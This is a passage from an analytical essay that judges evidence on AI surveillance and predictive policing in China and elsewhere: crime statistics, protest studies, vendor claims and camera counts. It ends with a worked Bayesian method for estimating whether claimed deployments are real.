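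The tenders fit this estimate. At the middle rate, a district that spent its whole budget of one to ten million yuan on computing could monitor about 840 to 8,400 cameras for a year. Industry insiders told Olcott that the first installations were in crowded city areas and around government and military buildings, as we would expect if police had to choose which cameras to upgrade. Suppliers also cut costs by putting cheaper chips in the cameras. Yaodu's 175 cameras would together produce fewer than 18 frames a second, which a few computers on site could handle.

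Searching footage after an incident is far cheaper than monitoring it continuously. Two hours of footage from 1,000 cameras, sampled at one frame every ten seconds, is 720,000 images. One chip processing ten images a second would take 20 hours and cost about $40, while 100 chips would take 12 minutes. Police with a description of a suspect can afford to search a whole district today.

But if two men take two seconds to hand over a bag, analyzing one frame every ten seconds gives a given camera only a one in five chance of capturing it. Catching nearly every handover would take a frame every second or two, which would require five to ten times as many chips. More frames also produce more false alerts. At 100,000 frames a second, a model that wrongly reported a protest in one frame in a million would do so more than 8,000 times a day, so operators would want it to detect a protest in several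 frames before raising an alarm.

### Forecasts in police software

Minxin Pei, a specialist in Chinese surveillance at Claremont McKenna College, told Olcott that the old system was bad at detecting the intentions of people the police were not already watching. A model that can find everyone in a city wearing a red hat doesn't show what any of them intend to do.

Many products that vendors describe as predictive detect something that has already started. A camera that reports a growing crowd gives police a few minutes' useful notice, but only after people have begun to gather. The success stories that Mozur and colleagues collected in 2022 are similar. In southern China, software flagged a marriage as suspicious when a woman applied to join her husband in Hong Kong, and police found that the couple had spent little time together. In the north, an alert about a man who kept entering a housing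 compound with different companions led police to a pyramid scheme. In both cases, the software flagged a pattern in existing records, and officers then investigated. The police and state media, who reported these cases, did not say how many innocent people the software had also flagged.

Other systems let officers write their own alarms. Software from the Shanghai company Yitu had a fill-in-the-blank menu that police could use, for example, to set an alarm for when four people with a history of protest entered the same park. Police in the tourist town of Yangshuo bought a system that would alert them when a foreigner without a work permit spent too long around language schools or bars. Such alarms can work well if the officers' suspicions are sound, but they don't discover kinds of threat that officers haven't already thought of.

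The Tianjin software that scores petitioners comes closer to a real forecast. It uses family and social relationships, past trips and personal circumstances, and has fields where officers can describe a person's temperament as "paranoid" or "short tempered". The procurement document requires the system to raise the risk level of people who have "low social status or went through a major tragedy". This is a manually written rule, and it would presumably raise the scores of many poor and bereaved people who never travel to petition.

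Still, the Tianjin forecast might be reasonably accurate. The people in the system have already complained to the authorities, and some have travelled to Beijing many times, so they are far more likely than the general public to travel there to complain. Past trips alone might predict most future ones. To show that the rest of the profile adds anything, the police would have to test whether the system's scores predict trips better than a list of people who went last year.

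### Why a patent shows only intent

In 2026 the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, collected patents for systems that would use AI to anticipate unrest. One, from the Fujian Police Academy, describes a system that would combine sound sensors, cameras and official reports to spot gatherings that might become protests. If the system missed one, the recordings would be used to improve it. Another patent, from a law university in Chongqing, is aimed at petitioners and would use cameras and noise sensors to detect heightened emotion where citizens meet officials. It would also rate people as high risk if they had no steady job for over a year, posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, or had reportedly not left home for at least seven days.

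To patent a method, an inventor has to describe something new that could work in principle, but does not have to build it, find a customer or measure how often it is right. Universities and companies also have reasons to file patents that are unrelated to police demand, such as advancing a researcher's career or improving a firm's standing with investors. The Chongqing patent could include precise thresholds such as "seven days" without evidence that people who stay at home for seven days are more dangerous than people who stay at home for five.

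A patented design may be far from use. A patent from Guizhou Normal University describes a system that would predict "social governance incidents" from reports of people's personality traits, emotional states and exposure to "negative cultural influences", with OpenAI's GPT models as the "core reasoning tool". The China Media Project points out that OpenAI has barred individual users in China since 2024, although businesses there can still use its models through Microsoft. Chinese police seem unlikely to send files on unstable citizens to an American company, so the patent probably doesn't describe a system that anyone was about to install.

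The China Media Project calls full deployment an open question but also says that AI "is being systematically integrated" into grassroots surveillance. Patents alone can't support the second claim. Olcott's tenders support it better, but only for video. A patent is more informative when other kinds of evidence match it, as the Zhangjiakou dashboard matched Origin Dynamic's design.

An undated CSET summary of papers by people in China's security forces found that computer vision was by far their most active area of AI research, and that the police specialised in subjects such as recognising faces, fingerprints and the way people walk. That would fit with the police being much further along in identification than in forecasting, though the newest language models may have changed this.

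### A forecast that somebody checked

To find a forecast that outsiders could compare with events, one has to look to an American town. Plainfield, New Jersey, paid $20,500 for a year of software from Geolitica, a company known as PredPol until 2021. The software used past crime reports to mark boxes on a map, each about 500 feet square, where it predicted a certain type of crime during a police shift of just over 11 hours. The Markup, an American news organisation, obtained the predictions from an unsecured server and the crime reports through a public records request. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) gives the results, and its *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains the method.

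Such tests are usually difficult because police act on the forecast. If officers go to a box and nothing happens, the prediction may have been wrong or the officers may have deterred the crime. But Plainfield's police hardly used the predictions. Patrols passed through only 129 of the 23,760 predicted boxes at the right time, which officials said was a coincidence, and The Markup left those out. The Markup counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the predicted type took place in the box during the shift. To be generous, it enlarged the boxes to 600 feet.

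| Type of crime, February to December 2018 | Predictions | Crimes reported | Crimes that matched a prediction | Predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,766 | 139 | 20 (14%) | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 (7%) | 0.1% |
| All predicted types | 23,760 | 336 | 34 (10%) | Under 0.5% |

Geolitica's well-known hit rate of under half a percent understates how well the software chose places. It issued 80 predictions a day in a town that had about one relevant crime a day. Even if each of the 336 crimes had fallen in exactly one predicted box, only 1.4 percent of the predictions would have been correct. The share of crimes that the software predicted, 10 percent, is a better measure of its skill.

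The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which is about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so a box placed at random for a random shift would have contained a reported robbery or assault about once in 2,100 tries. Geolitica's boxes contained one about once in 180 tries, roughly 12 times as often. For burglary, they did only two or three times better than chance.

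Beating random guesses isn't hard, though, because crime clusters. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which 4.5 percent of the city's blocks accounted for half of reported crime over 14 years. A sergeant with a map of last year's robberies would also do better than chance. Officers in Elgin, Illinois, told their chief, Ana Lalley, that they could make similar predictions from experience. Even with the better figure, officers would have to work about 180 shifts of 11 hours each to be in the right box for one robbery or assault.

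Counting unreported crimes would raise the hit rate somewhat. If victims reported only 41 percent of violent crimes, as a federal survey found, the true hit rate for robbery and assault would still be under 2 percent.

Before the analysis appeared, Geolitica's website had a testimonial from a Plainfield sergeant, who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted location and said he had trained more than 100 officers to use the prediction boxes. A Plainfield captain told The Markup that he did not believe the department had used the software much, if at all. The Markup also asked 37 other police departments to name an arrest that resulted directly from a Geolitica prediction, and none could.

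Chinese police in 2026 have far more data on each person and much better models than Geolitica had in 2018, so its software's results don't show what they can do. But burglary is in some ways easier to forecast than protest, because it happens regularly, often in the same places, and leaves a report that shows whether the forecast was right. The police in Tianjin could check their software by running it for six months without showing officers its forecasts, then counting how many came true. They may have done so privately.

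### What language models change

Schneier argues that computers and networks made mass surveillance possible, and that AI now makes mass spying possible. By spying he means understanding what people are doing and saying, which used to take a human analyst for each target. If 10,000 alerts arrive and each file takes ten minutes to read, one officer would need about 200 working days. A language model could read the files in an hour or so and pass on the 100 that looked most serious. This weakens Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument that a government must choose between checking alerts and acting quickly. Officers would still have to visit people, but would make far fewer wasted visits if the model chose well.

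How well a model chooses among alerts depends on what the records contain. It can discard an alert when they hold an innocent explanation, such as a hospital appointment in Beijing. If nothing in the records distinguishes the one person who will protest from the thousand who won't, reading them faster doesn't make that person easier to find. A model may also use entries that an official made up to write a convincing account of why someone is dangerous.

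Language models also help police keep up when people change their behaviour. If petitioners learn to switch cars, an officer with older tools needs a supplier to build a new detector, but an officer with a language model can type a search for people who change vehicles. Someone still has to think of that search, and the petitioners can change tactics again.

Weber describes how the authorities misjudged a crowd in Henan province in 2024. Students there began riding shared bicycles at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, 65 kilometres away, to eat dumplings, and tens of thousands joined. The authorities had cameras, drones and AI to watch the rides for weeks, but the scale still shocked them. Most of the riders were cheerful and many carried the national flag, so a system that scored people for anger or past protests would have found little. The number of bicycles hired each evening would have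 been a better guide, and it could have been tracked in a spreadsheet.

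## Do the systems reduce crime or protest?

A surveillance system that works badly can still reduce crime if people believe it works, as the jaywalkers of Xiangyang apparently did. A very accurate system may change nothing if officers ignore its alerts or would have caught the same people anyway. We therefore can't judge effectiveness, the last of the eight stages, from accuracy tests alone. We also need data on outcomes, such as the number of burglaries or protests, and an estimate of what that number would have been without the system.

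### The 12.8 percent fall in Chinese crime

Beijing Review wrote in August 2026 that criminal cases in China fell 12.8 percent in 2025, and called AI a main driver of the country's growing safety. Its examples include robots in Wuxi that warn riders without helmets, software that flags suspicious video calls, and earthquake alerts that reach more than 400 million people. The article's use of "safety" therefore covers more than the crime figure measures, since earthquake alerts don't reduce crime.

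To credit AI with the fall in crime, we would have to know whether crime was already falling, what happened in places without the technology, and whether the police counted crimes the same way in both years.

Xinhua's *China sees 25.7-pct drop in criminal cases in 2024* (2025) reports a fall twice as large as the one the following year. For every 100 cases police recorded in 2023, they recorded 74 in 2024 and 65 in 2025. If cases had kept falling at the 2024 rate, the 2025 figure would have been 55. The public security minister issued the directive behind the AI camera upgrade only in 2024, so few of the new systems can have been running when crime fell fastest. Police did have older face recognition then, but they had used it for years.

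Crime fell in other places too. The figures in this table come from *Nation's crime rate touched record low last year* (Yang, 2026), *China sees further gains in public safety as criminal cases fall* (Xinhua, 2026), *PH crime rate down 12.4% in 2025* (a Philippine news report, 2026), and *Law and order situation in Hong Kong in 2025* (Hong Kong Police Force, 2026).

| Place and period | What police counted | Change from a year earlier |
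|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, 2025 | All criminal cases | −12.8% |
| Mainland China, 2025 | Serious violent crime | −4.7% |
| Mainland China, 2025 | Theft, robbery, fraud and similar offences | −21.2% |
| Mainland China, first half of 2026 | All criminal cases | −16.5% |
| Philippines, 2025 | Seven "focus crimes", from theft to murder | −12.4% |
| Hong Kong, 2025 | All crime | −5.9% |
| Hong Kong, 2025 | Violent crime | −15.9% |

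In the United States, crime fell in every category in 2024, after a post-pandemic spike, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Crime down in every category in 2024, FBI report says* (2025). Violent crime in Hong Kong fell faster than serious violent crime on the mainland, a year before Hong Kong police switched on face recognition across their street cameras. These comparisons are rough because each police force defines crimes differently, but they show that recorded crime can fall by a tenth or more in a year without China's AI. It would be much better to compare Chinese cities that upgraded their cameras in 2024 with similar cities that waited, and the ministry presumably has the data.

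AI's role is most believable in fraud prevention. According to Beijing Review, police models look for patterns such as repeated video calls from unknown accounts and send warnings to local officers, who try to reach the victim before any money moves. *公安部副部长亮出上半年治安成绩单* (Li, 2026), a Chinese report on a July ministry briefing, states that officers dissuaded 2.9 million people in person from falling for fraud in the first half of 2026, while telecom and online fraud cases fell by 15.6 percent. If the models identified the right people to visit, they deserve some of the credit, along with the officers who visited them.

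Ordinary theft, robbery and fraud fell by 38.9 percent in the same six months, more than twice as fast. Cameras may have deterred some thieves, but so may the declining use of cash. Chinese shoppers already paid by phone 50 times as often as Americans in 2017, according to *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The ministry also pointed to a campaign to find and settle local disputes, which relies more on officers and mediators than on software.

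### Can anyone trust the count?

Police record only some of the crimes reported to them, so a change in the share they record changes the crime figures even if crime stays the same. Jianhua Xu (2017), in *Legitimization Imperative*, cites a survey of more than 300 Chinese police stations that the Ministry of Public Security sponsored. Officers recorded about 31 percent of reported crimes in 1988 and 59 percent in 1990, after the ministry had told them to be more accurate. That improvement alone would have nearly doubled recorded crime. Conversely, a force that went from recording 60 percent of reported crimes to recording 52 percent would show a fall of about 13 percent even if crime had not changed.

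Xu studied Guangzhou, where official crime figures fell by more than two-thirds between 2000 and 2010. He compared the figures with victim surveys, interviewed police and did fieldwork in the places the crime reports described, and concluded that the fall came from manipulation of the data. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Guangzhou's police commissioner had a target of 60,000 cases for 2015 and announced 59,985. A research team under the criminologist Bakken put the real number at about 2.5 million. The official count was lower partly because police left out migrant workers, who make up half the city's population.

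This evidence covers one city at least a decade ago, and police in democracies have also manipulated crime statistics, as Atlanta's did before the 1996 Olympics, according to Xu. The evidence doesn't show that the 2025 figure of 12.8 percent is false, but it is a good reason not to treat that figure as a measurement of crime.

Two other figures suggest that at least part of the decline is real. Homicides are hard to hide, and the ministry says they fell to their lowest level on record in early 2026. The annual work report of the Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026), which heads China's prosecution service, says that 1.404 million people were prosecuted in 2025, down 13.9 percent. Police are most inclined to leave cases unrecorded when they can't solve them, and those cases would never have reached a prosecutor. If unrecorded cases explained the whole decline, prosecutions should have fallen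 less. However, the report also describes a policy of combining leniency with severity, so prosecutors may have chosen to charge fewer people.

The prosecution figures are also slight evidence against the idea that AI might have helped by solving more crimes. If cameras and software were solving a growing share of crimes, the number of people prosecuted per recorded case should have risen, but it fell by about 1 percent. This ratio can't show whether AI deterred crime, because a crime that nobody commits produces neither a case nor a defendant.

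### Huawei's Safe Cities

Vendors make similar claims abroad, where outsiders can sometimes look up police figures. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, sells governments cameras, face recognition and command centres as "Safe City" systems. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019) counted 73 agreements in 52 countries and checked some of the benefits Huawei advertised.

One Huawei presentation claimed that in a place identified only as "XX Safe City", violent crime had fallen by 15 percent, the share of cases solved had risen by 45 percent, and citizen satisfaction had risen from 60.2 to 98.3 percent. Huawei gave no location, dates or sources, so nobody can check these figures. They provide almost no evidence of the system's effects, even though the decimal points make them look like measurements.

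Huawei's claim about Kenya was easier to check. The company said that crime in the areas its systems covered fell by 46 percent in 2015, the year after installation. The national police reported a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the two cities with the equipment. By 2017, Nairobi's reported crime was higher than before the systems were installed.

The comparison is imperfect because police figures cover whole cities and Huawei's covered only the areas with its equipment. Crime might have fallen near the cameras and moved elsewhere. The 46 percent figure could then be accurate for those areas, but a city that pays for cameras wants less crime overall.

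Huawei replied that before-and-after crime statistics can be misleading, according to BloombergQuint's *Huawei's Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*. This is true because a better emergency line, for instance, encourages people to report more crimes, so recorded crime can rise while actual crime falls. Nairobi's increase is therefore weak evidence that the system failed, but the same objection applies equally to Huawei's own 46 percent figure, which also came from a before-and-after comparison.

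### Telling cause from effect in protests

Protest is harder to study than crime because surveillance and unrest affect each other. Chinese localities spend more on digital surveillance after a lot of collective action. Violent protests raise spending most, and the protesters' demands make no significant difference. A simple comparison of cities would therefore find more cameras where there are more protests, which could wrongly suggest that cameras cause protests. A before-and-after comparison can instead make cameras look more effective than they are, because police tend to buy them after an unusually bad period, and a calmer one would often have followed anyway.

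In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to get around this problem. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 to about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The episodes came from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news articles. From the contracts, they picked out those in which police and related offices bought from 7,837 companies that make face recognition.

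They found that more unrest in a city led its police to buy more AI in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher than usual in the quarters before the unrest, so police were mostly reacting to it rather than preparing for it. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and a year later they were hiring fewer officers, with a larger share of the recruits in desk jobs.

To measure the opposite effect, Beraja and colleagues needed something that changes the amount of unrest but that police purchases can't influence. They gave a program 18 kinds of weather data, along with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, and let it choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere was among the strongest. They then asked whether this "conducive weather" led to fewer incidents in cities whose police already owned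 more AI. In simplified form, the equation is:

unrest = a × weather + b × (weather × AI stock) + other factors

Beraja and colleagues measured weather, unrest and police AI in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each typically varies. They estimated that in a city with an average stock of police AI, one unit of weather conducive to unrest adds 0.92 units of unrest. In a city with one unit more AI, it adds 0.69, a reduction of a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect.

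The estimate of a quarter is uncertain. With the fullest set of controls, the standard error implies a range from about 2 percent to a little over 50 percent, so the study is much better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

The study's weakest point is that cities did not get police AI at random. Cities with more of it may also be richer, better run or more repressive in other ways. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for income, population and government revenue, and found that a history of unrest doesn't explain the result. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies made no clear difference, so being modern and quick to adopt technology doesn't explain it either.

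The measure of unrest is also imperfect. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Officials who buy surveillance might also be better at keeping unrest out of the news. Beraja and colleagues respond that the results are similar for all three kinds of event, which censors would probably treat differently. That is reassuring, but a local government could still be hiding all three.

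In a footnote, they write that they do not take China's political stability to rest primarily on AI. The CSIS article on their work is less careful and includes the heading "AI Tech Prevents Future Unrest". The data end in 2020, and the equation can't distinguish a camera that identified an organiser from one that only frightened people into staying at home.

### Software, cameras and people on foot

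Other research supports the finding that cameras do little by themselves. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026), a paper presented at a conference in August, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. Protests were rarer within about 200 metres of the most heavily watched places, and there were signs that some had moved 200 to 400 metres away.

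This finding is an association, and the study has no outside factor, such as the weather, to isolate the cause. It also relies on purchasing records, as Beraja and colleagues did, so the two studies could share some errors. The 200-metre result is more persuasive, because a city's wealth or politics can't easily explain a difference between one block and the next. Police choose where to put cameras, but they would normally put them where they expect protests, which would make any deterrent effect look smaller.

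Xu Xu (2020) compared Chinese counties before and after they got digital surveillance systems and found that security spending and arrests of political activists both rose. More arrests could explain a fall in unrest, but they don't show that police arrested the right people.

Software may also get credit for work that people do. In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) describes neighbourhood agents with red armbands who visit residents, settle complaints and warn those who persist. Many neighbourhoods score these agents out of ten each month, deducting one point for skipping patrol records and two to five for letting a complaint grow into collective action. Guo's statistics link both agents and cameras to fewer protests, but only having more agents made complaints less likely to turn into unrest. The result for cameras differs from those in the other two studies, perhaps because Guo measured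 cameras differently.

The state also monitors its own neighbourhood staff. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, studied 51,611 procurement contracts, including some for phones that track these workers' movements and require them to upload live photographs from their rounds. Cities that monitored staff this way had fewer protests, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). The technology is simple, since a phone's location is enough to show that a worker stayed at home.

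Zhang's result makes it harder to read *AI-tocracy* as proof of what face recognition can do. Beraja and colleagues counted "smart city" and urban management offices among the security buyers, and those offices may well be the ones that buy tools for supervising neighbourhood staff. A face recognition company could sell a city both kinds of system in the same year. Better supervision of staff on foot might then explain some of the one-quarter reduction, which would matter a great deal to a foreign analyst trying to judge the software.

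### Moscow, the White Paper protests and Iran

Single events can test particular abilities but can't measure an average effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that Nikolay Glukhin, a lone protester whom Moscow police identified with metro cameras in 2019, took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled in 2023 that mass face recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction, but Glukhin's complaint predated its exit.

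Glukhin had a reason to emphasise that police had used face recognition, since his case depended on it, but no reason to make the system look more capable than it was. His case is good evidence that in 2019 Moscow police could identify one person in a place where everyone passes through the same gates and corridors. It doesn't show how often the system made errors. It also doesn't show that the system could stop protests, since Glukhin had already held his.

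In October 2022, days before a Communist Party congress, banners appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge with slogans against the surveillance state and "the dictator". The White Paper protests followed in several Chinese cities a month later. The authorities failed to prevent the first protest even though a system that could forecast dissent would have been most likely to do so in the capital just before a congress. They failed to prevent the later protests even though they knew after Sitong Bridge that people were angry.

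Two failures aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because protests that police prevent rarely make the news. Police may have stopped dozens of others that autumn. But the two failures do refute the strongest version of the claim, that the system predicts unrest and stops it.

The authorities had more success identifying participants afterwards, and evidently identified at least those they detained. As with the arrest of the lawyer Xu Zhiyong, outsiders can't tell whether police relied on cameras, phones or informers. We also don't know what share of the participants they identified, because people who never heard from police may have escaped the cameras, or police may have identified them and left them alone.

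The Iranian government installed cameras to enforce its dress code after the protests that began in 2022. Detecting uncovered hair is simpler than predicting what a woman is planning, but to punish her, police also need to identify her by matching her image with a photograph on file. The installation is well established, but women's continued defiance doesn't show whether the cameras work. The cameras may be accurate and women may have decided to ignore them, or the cameras may be unable to identify anyone.

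Iran's cameras did not deter enough women to restore the dress code. In January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979, which reached all 31 provinces. The government used live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have passed 30,000. A system designed to look for headscarves was never likely to prevent an uprising, so we can learn little about its accuracy from the protests. They are strong evidence, though, that fear of cameras, which had helped the government control the streets, stops deterring people when enough of them are angry at once.

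Still, more women might have gone uncovered on ordinary days without the cameras. A fine or a threatening message could have persuaded some to wear a scarf on a particular street. To find out, researchers would have to count headscarves on similar streets with and without cameras, before and after installation.

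## How can analysts turn mixed evidence into a calibrated estimate?

Counting headscarves on matched streets in Iran would answer one question about the cameras there, but no government is likely to let outsiders do it. Analysts usually have a press release, a contract and perhaps a leaked file, and these may point in different directions. They can still combine them into a probability, and they can write it down in a form that lets other people check it later. One way to do this has seven steps:

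1. Write the claim so that some observation could prove it false.
2. Decide which stage of deployment it concerns.
3. Find out how often similar claims have held up, and start from that share.
4. List the evidence for each stage.
5. Check whether any of the sources share an origin.
6. Estimate each item's likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.
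7. State the resulting probability, with a date for reviewing it.

### Claims that could be false

"The city uses AI to recognise faces" is almost impossible to disprove, because one working camera in a town hall lobby would make it true. An analyst could instead test this claim: "On 1 December 2026, the city's police are comparing faces from at least 100 street cameras with a watchlist of at least 10,000 people, and alerts reach an officer within a minute." This claim concerns the connected stage, and the accuracy of the alerts needs a separate probability.

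The stage also affects how strong a document is as evidence. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese army. Some were for tools that would process news, social media and business data to predict social unrest. These requests are strong evidence that the army wants such tools, but their likelihood ratio for the claim that it has them is about one, or a little lower, since an army with a working tool has less reason to request it. Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, and Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the army was experimenting.

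### Starting from past claims

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes someone has checked. The Sharp Eyes target for 2020 is unusually useful because surveillance claims rarely come with a deadline. Under the 2015 guideline, cameras were to cover key public areas and authorities were to share the footage.

China probably came close to its target for coverage, though officials decided which places counted as "key". Police systems were still poorly connected when Peterson described them in 2020 and Weber in 2025, so it missed its target for sharing. An analyst who had given both targets an 80 percent chance in 2015 would have been about right on coverage but badly wrong on sharing.

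The other claims in this table all come from cases in earlier sections.

| Claim | Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp Eyes will cover key public areas by 2020 | Installed | Close, by officials' own definition |
| Shawan will build a county-wide camera system | Installed | Largely in place by 2019 |
| Authorities will share Sharp Eyes footage by 2020 | Connected | Missed |
| Xiangyang's screen identifies jaywalkers automatically | Connected | False, since people matched the faces by hand |
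| London's newer face recognition is nearly always right when it raises an alert | Accurate | Held up in the public log |
| Geolitica's predictions help the police in Plainfield | Used by officers | The police hardly used them |
| Huawei's system cut crime by 46 percent in Kenya | Effective | Police figures for the two cities did not support it |

The evidence supported both claims about installation, but only one of the five about later stages. Two cases are too few to conclude that installation claims are always true. Laplace's rule corrects for small samples by adding one to the successes and two to the total, which gives estimates of 3 out of 4 (0.75) for installation and 2 out of 7 (about 0.29) for the later stages.

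The list is short and hand-picked, and it mixes countries, vendors and police forces. Reporters also tend to investigate claims that look doubtful, so the true share for ordinary claims is probably higher than 0.29. But a rough starting point is still better than judging each announcement by how impressive it sounds.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A city says its police use live facial recognition on the street. Three of ten similar announcements by other cities turned out to be true, so the analyst starts with a probability of 0.30, called the prior.

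The arithmetic is easier with odds than with probabilities:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 0.30 is odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. To find a likelihood ratio, the analyst estimates how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false, then divides the first estimate by the second.

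| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity in local media | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| Award notice for a face recognition system | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.51 |
| Tender complaining that cameras are not linked | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Leaked logs of matches | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.80 |

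The publicity barely moves the estimate because the city would probably have boasted either way. An award notice is stronger evidence, although a city can buy a system and never connect it. The complaint in the tender cuts the odds by more than half. The three likelihood ratios multiply to 0.96, which leaves the estimate at 0.29, almost exactly where it began.

The leaked match logs raise the estimate to 0.80. A forger could have made them, or a contractor could have filled a test system with real people's data, as someone apparently did in Zhangjiakou, and these possibilities limit the likelihood ratio. If researchers phoned people in the logs and confirmed that police had stopped them at the recorded times, a ratio of 50 or 100 would be reasonable.

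Missing evidence also has a likelihood ratio. If the analyst had searched for the award notice and not found it, the ratio would have been 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or 0.57. In a region where officials delete sensitive notices, a search might find one only 10 percent of the time if the claim were true and 5 percent if it were false. The ratio for finding nothing would then be 0.95, and the analyst should hardly change the estimate.

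Two analysts can reasonably disagree about the prior and about how far to trust the logs. It is worth checking how much that matters.

| Prior | Logs worth 3 | Logs worth 10 | Logs worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The estimate ranges from about one in four to near certainty. A single figure of 0.80 does not show that range, so the analyst should publish the ratios along with the result. Writing down the ratios before multiplying them also helps, because it is tempting to adjust them if the result looks wrong.

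The 0.80 applies only to the claim about live matching. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that most alerts are right if the system runs, a 50 percent chance that officers routinely act on them if most are right, and a 30 percent chance that crime falls if officers act. The probability that the system runs, is accurate, gets used and cuts crime is 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.30, or about 0.07. Crime could also fall because people fear the cameras, but that claim would need its own estimate.

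The analyst might write the final estimate as, "We think there is an 80 percent chance that the city's police were matching faces live on 1 December 2026, based mainly on one set of leaked logs. We will review this estimate in June 2027, or sooner if the city publishes a maintenance contract." The estimate needs a review date because the city may fix the unlinked cameras within a year.

### When two sources share one origin

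Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each item adds new information. Suppose a second newspaper publishes match logs from the same city. If the logs come from a different leaker, the analyst can multiply by ten again, and the probability rises from 0.80 to 0.98. If the same person gave the files to both newspapers, the second article adds nothing and the estimate stays at 0.80. Multiplying by ten anyway would put the chance that the claim is false at 2.4 percent instead of 20 percent.

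Sources can also partly overlap. A second leaker from the same police department might have copied the files from the same test server, but might also confirm details the first could not have known. The analyst has to judge how much more likely the second leak is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the first leak. If it is 1.5 times as likely, the estimate rises to 0.86.

Overlap among weak sources matters less. If the local newspaper based its story on the award notice, the story adds no separate evidence, and the final estimate falls only from 0.80 to 0.77.

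To find a shared origin, an analyst has to trace each report back to the first person who saw the evidence. Repeated mistakes and identical unusual figures are good clues. For example, the New York Times, NDTV, LatestLY and the OECD database all described Geedge's profiling project, but their accounts go back to one Vanderbilt paper and one leak.

### How many cameras does China have?

The same procedure helps with the most repeated number in the subject, the count of China's cameras. Published counts run from 20 million to 700 million, largely because "cameras" can mean cameras sold, cameras installed, cameras covering public areas, or cameras that police can view on a network.

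In 2018 Mozur wrote that China had an estimated 200 million cameras, four times as many as the United States, but did not name the source of the estimate. Unnamed analysts expected almost 300 million by 2020.

*The New York Times Built a Functioning Private Facial Recognition System*, an undated web article, gives a much larger figure for the same year, describing a planned network of 626 million cameras "stationed in public spaces" and monitored with face recognition. That number is very probably the sum of two figures from the market research firm IHS Markit that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2017: about 176 million cameras already in public and private hands, and a forecast of 450 million new ones by 2020. Chen's figure of 170 million for 2017 looks like the first of these, rounded down.

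Adding the figures gives the right total only if no cameras wore out. If cameras last five years and the 176 million were evenly spread in age, about 141 million of them would have needed replacing by the end of 2020, leaving a total of 485 million. If they last eight years, the total is 538 million. The article also described private cameras as public, and separate purchases as a single network with face recognition.

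Estimates of a little over 500 million have a similar source. In late 2019 IHS Markit forecast that the world would have more than a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021, with slightly more than half in China. This fits the corrected sum but does not independently confirm it, since both rest on the same firm's research. IHS Markit's forecast also conflicts with Mozur's forecast of almost 300 million. To get from 626 million to 300 million, China would have had to scrap, export or store 326 million cameras, nearly twice as many as it had at the start. The forecasters were probably counting different things.

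The origin of the 700 million figure is the least clear. Weber uses it, and so did the German regional newspaper Walsroder Zeitung in a June 2026 headline, *700 Millionen Kameras in China*. It may reflect newer sales data. It also equals about one camera for every two people in China, so someone may have calculated it from that ratio.

These totals don't help much in judging what police can see, because most of the cameras presumably belong to shops, offices and households. Local counts of government cameras are a better guide.

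| Place | Government cameras | Residents | Same rate across China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pingyi, 2016 | 28,500 | 1 million | 40 million |
| Shawan, if it built its whole 2017 plan | 5,275 | 200,000 | 37 million |
| Beijing, 2019 | 200,000 | 22 million | 13 million |

These places are hardly a fair sample. Pingyi was the national model and Shawan is in Xinjiang, so both probably had more cameras than an average county. But the results are of the same order of magnitude as the 20 million cameras that state media attributed to Skynet, a figure from a different source. Governments in China therefore probably ran tens of millions of cameras around 2020, not hundreds of millions. If one camera in 70 or 80 was for recognising faces, as in Shawan and Chongxin, 40 million government cameras would have included 500,000 to 570,000 facial recognition cameras.

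Police have upgraded many cameras since then and gained access to more private ones. For December 2026, an analyst might reasonably estimate an 80 percent chance that China has more than 400 million working cameras of all kinds, and a 25 percent chance that more than 100 million of them feed live video to a government network. Both numbers are judgments, and a new survey of procurement notices would be a good reason to revise the second.

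### What "likely" means

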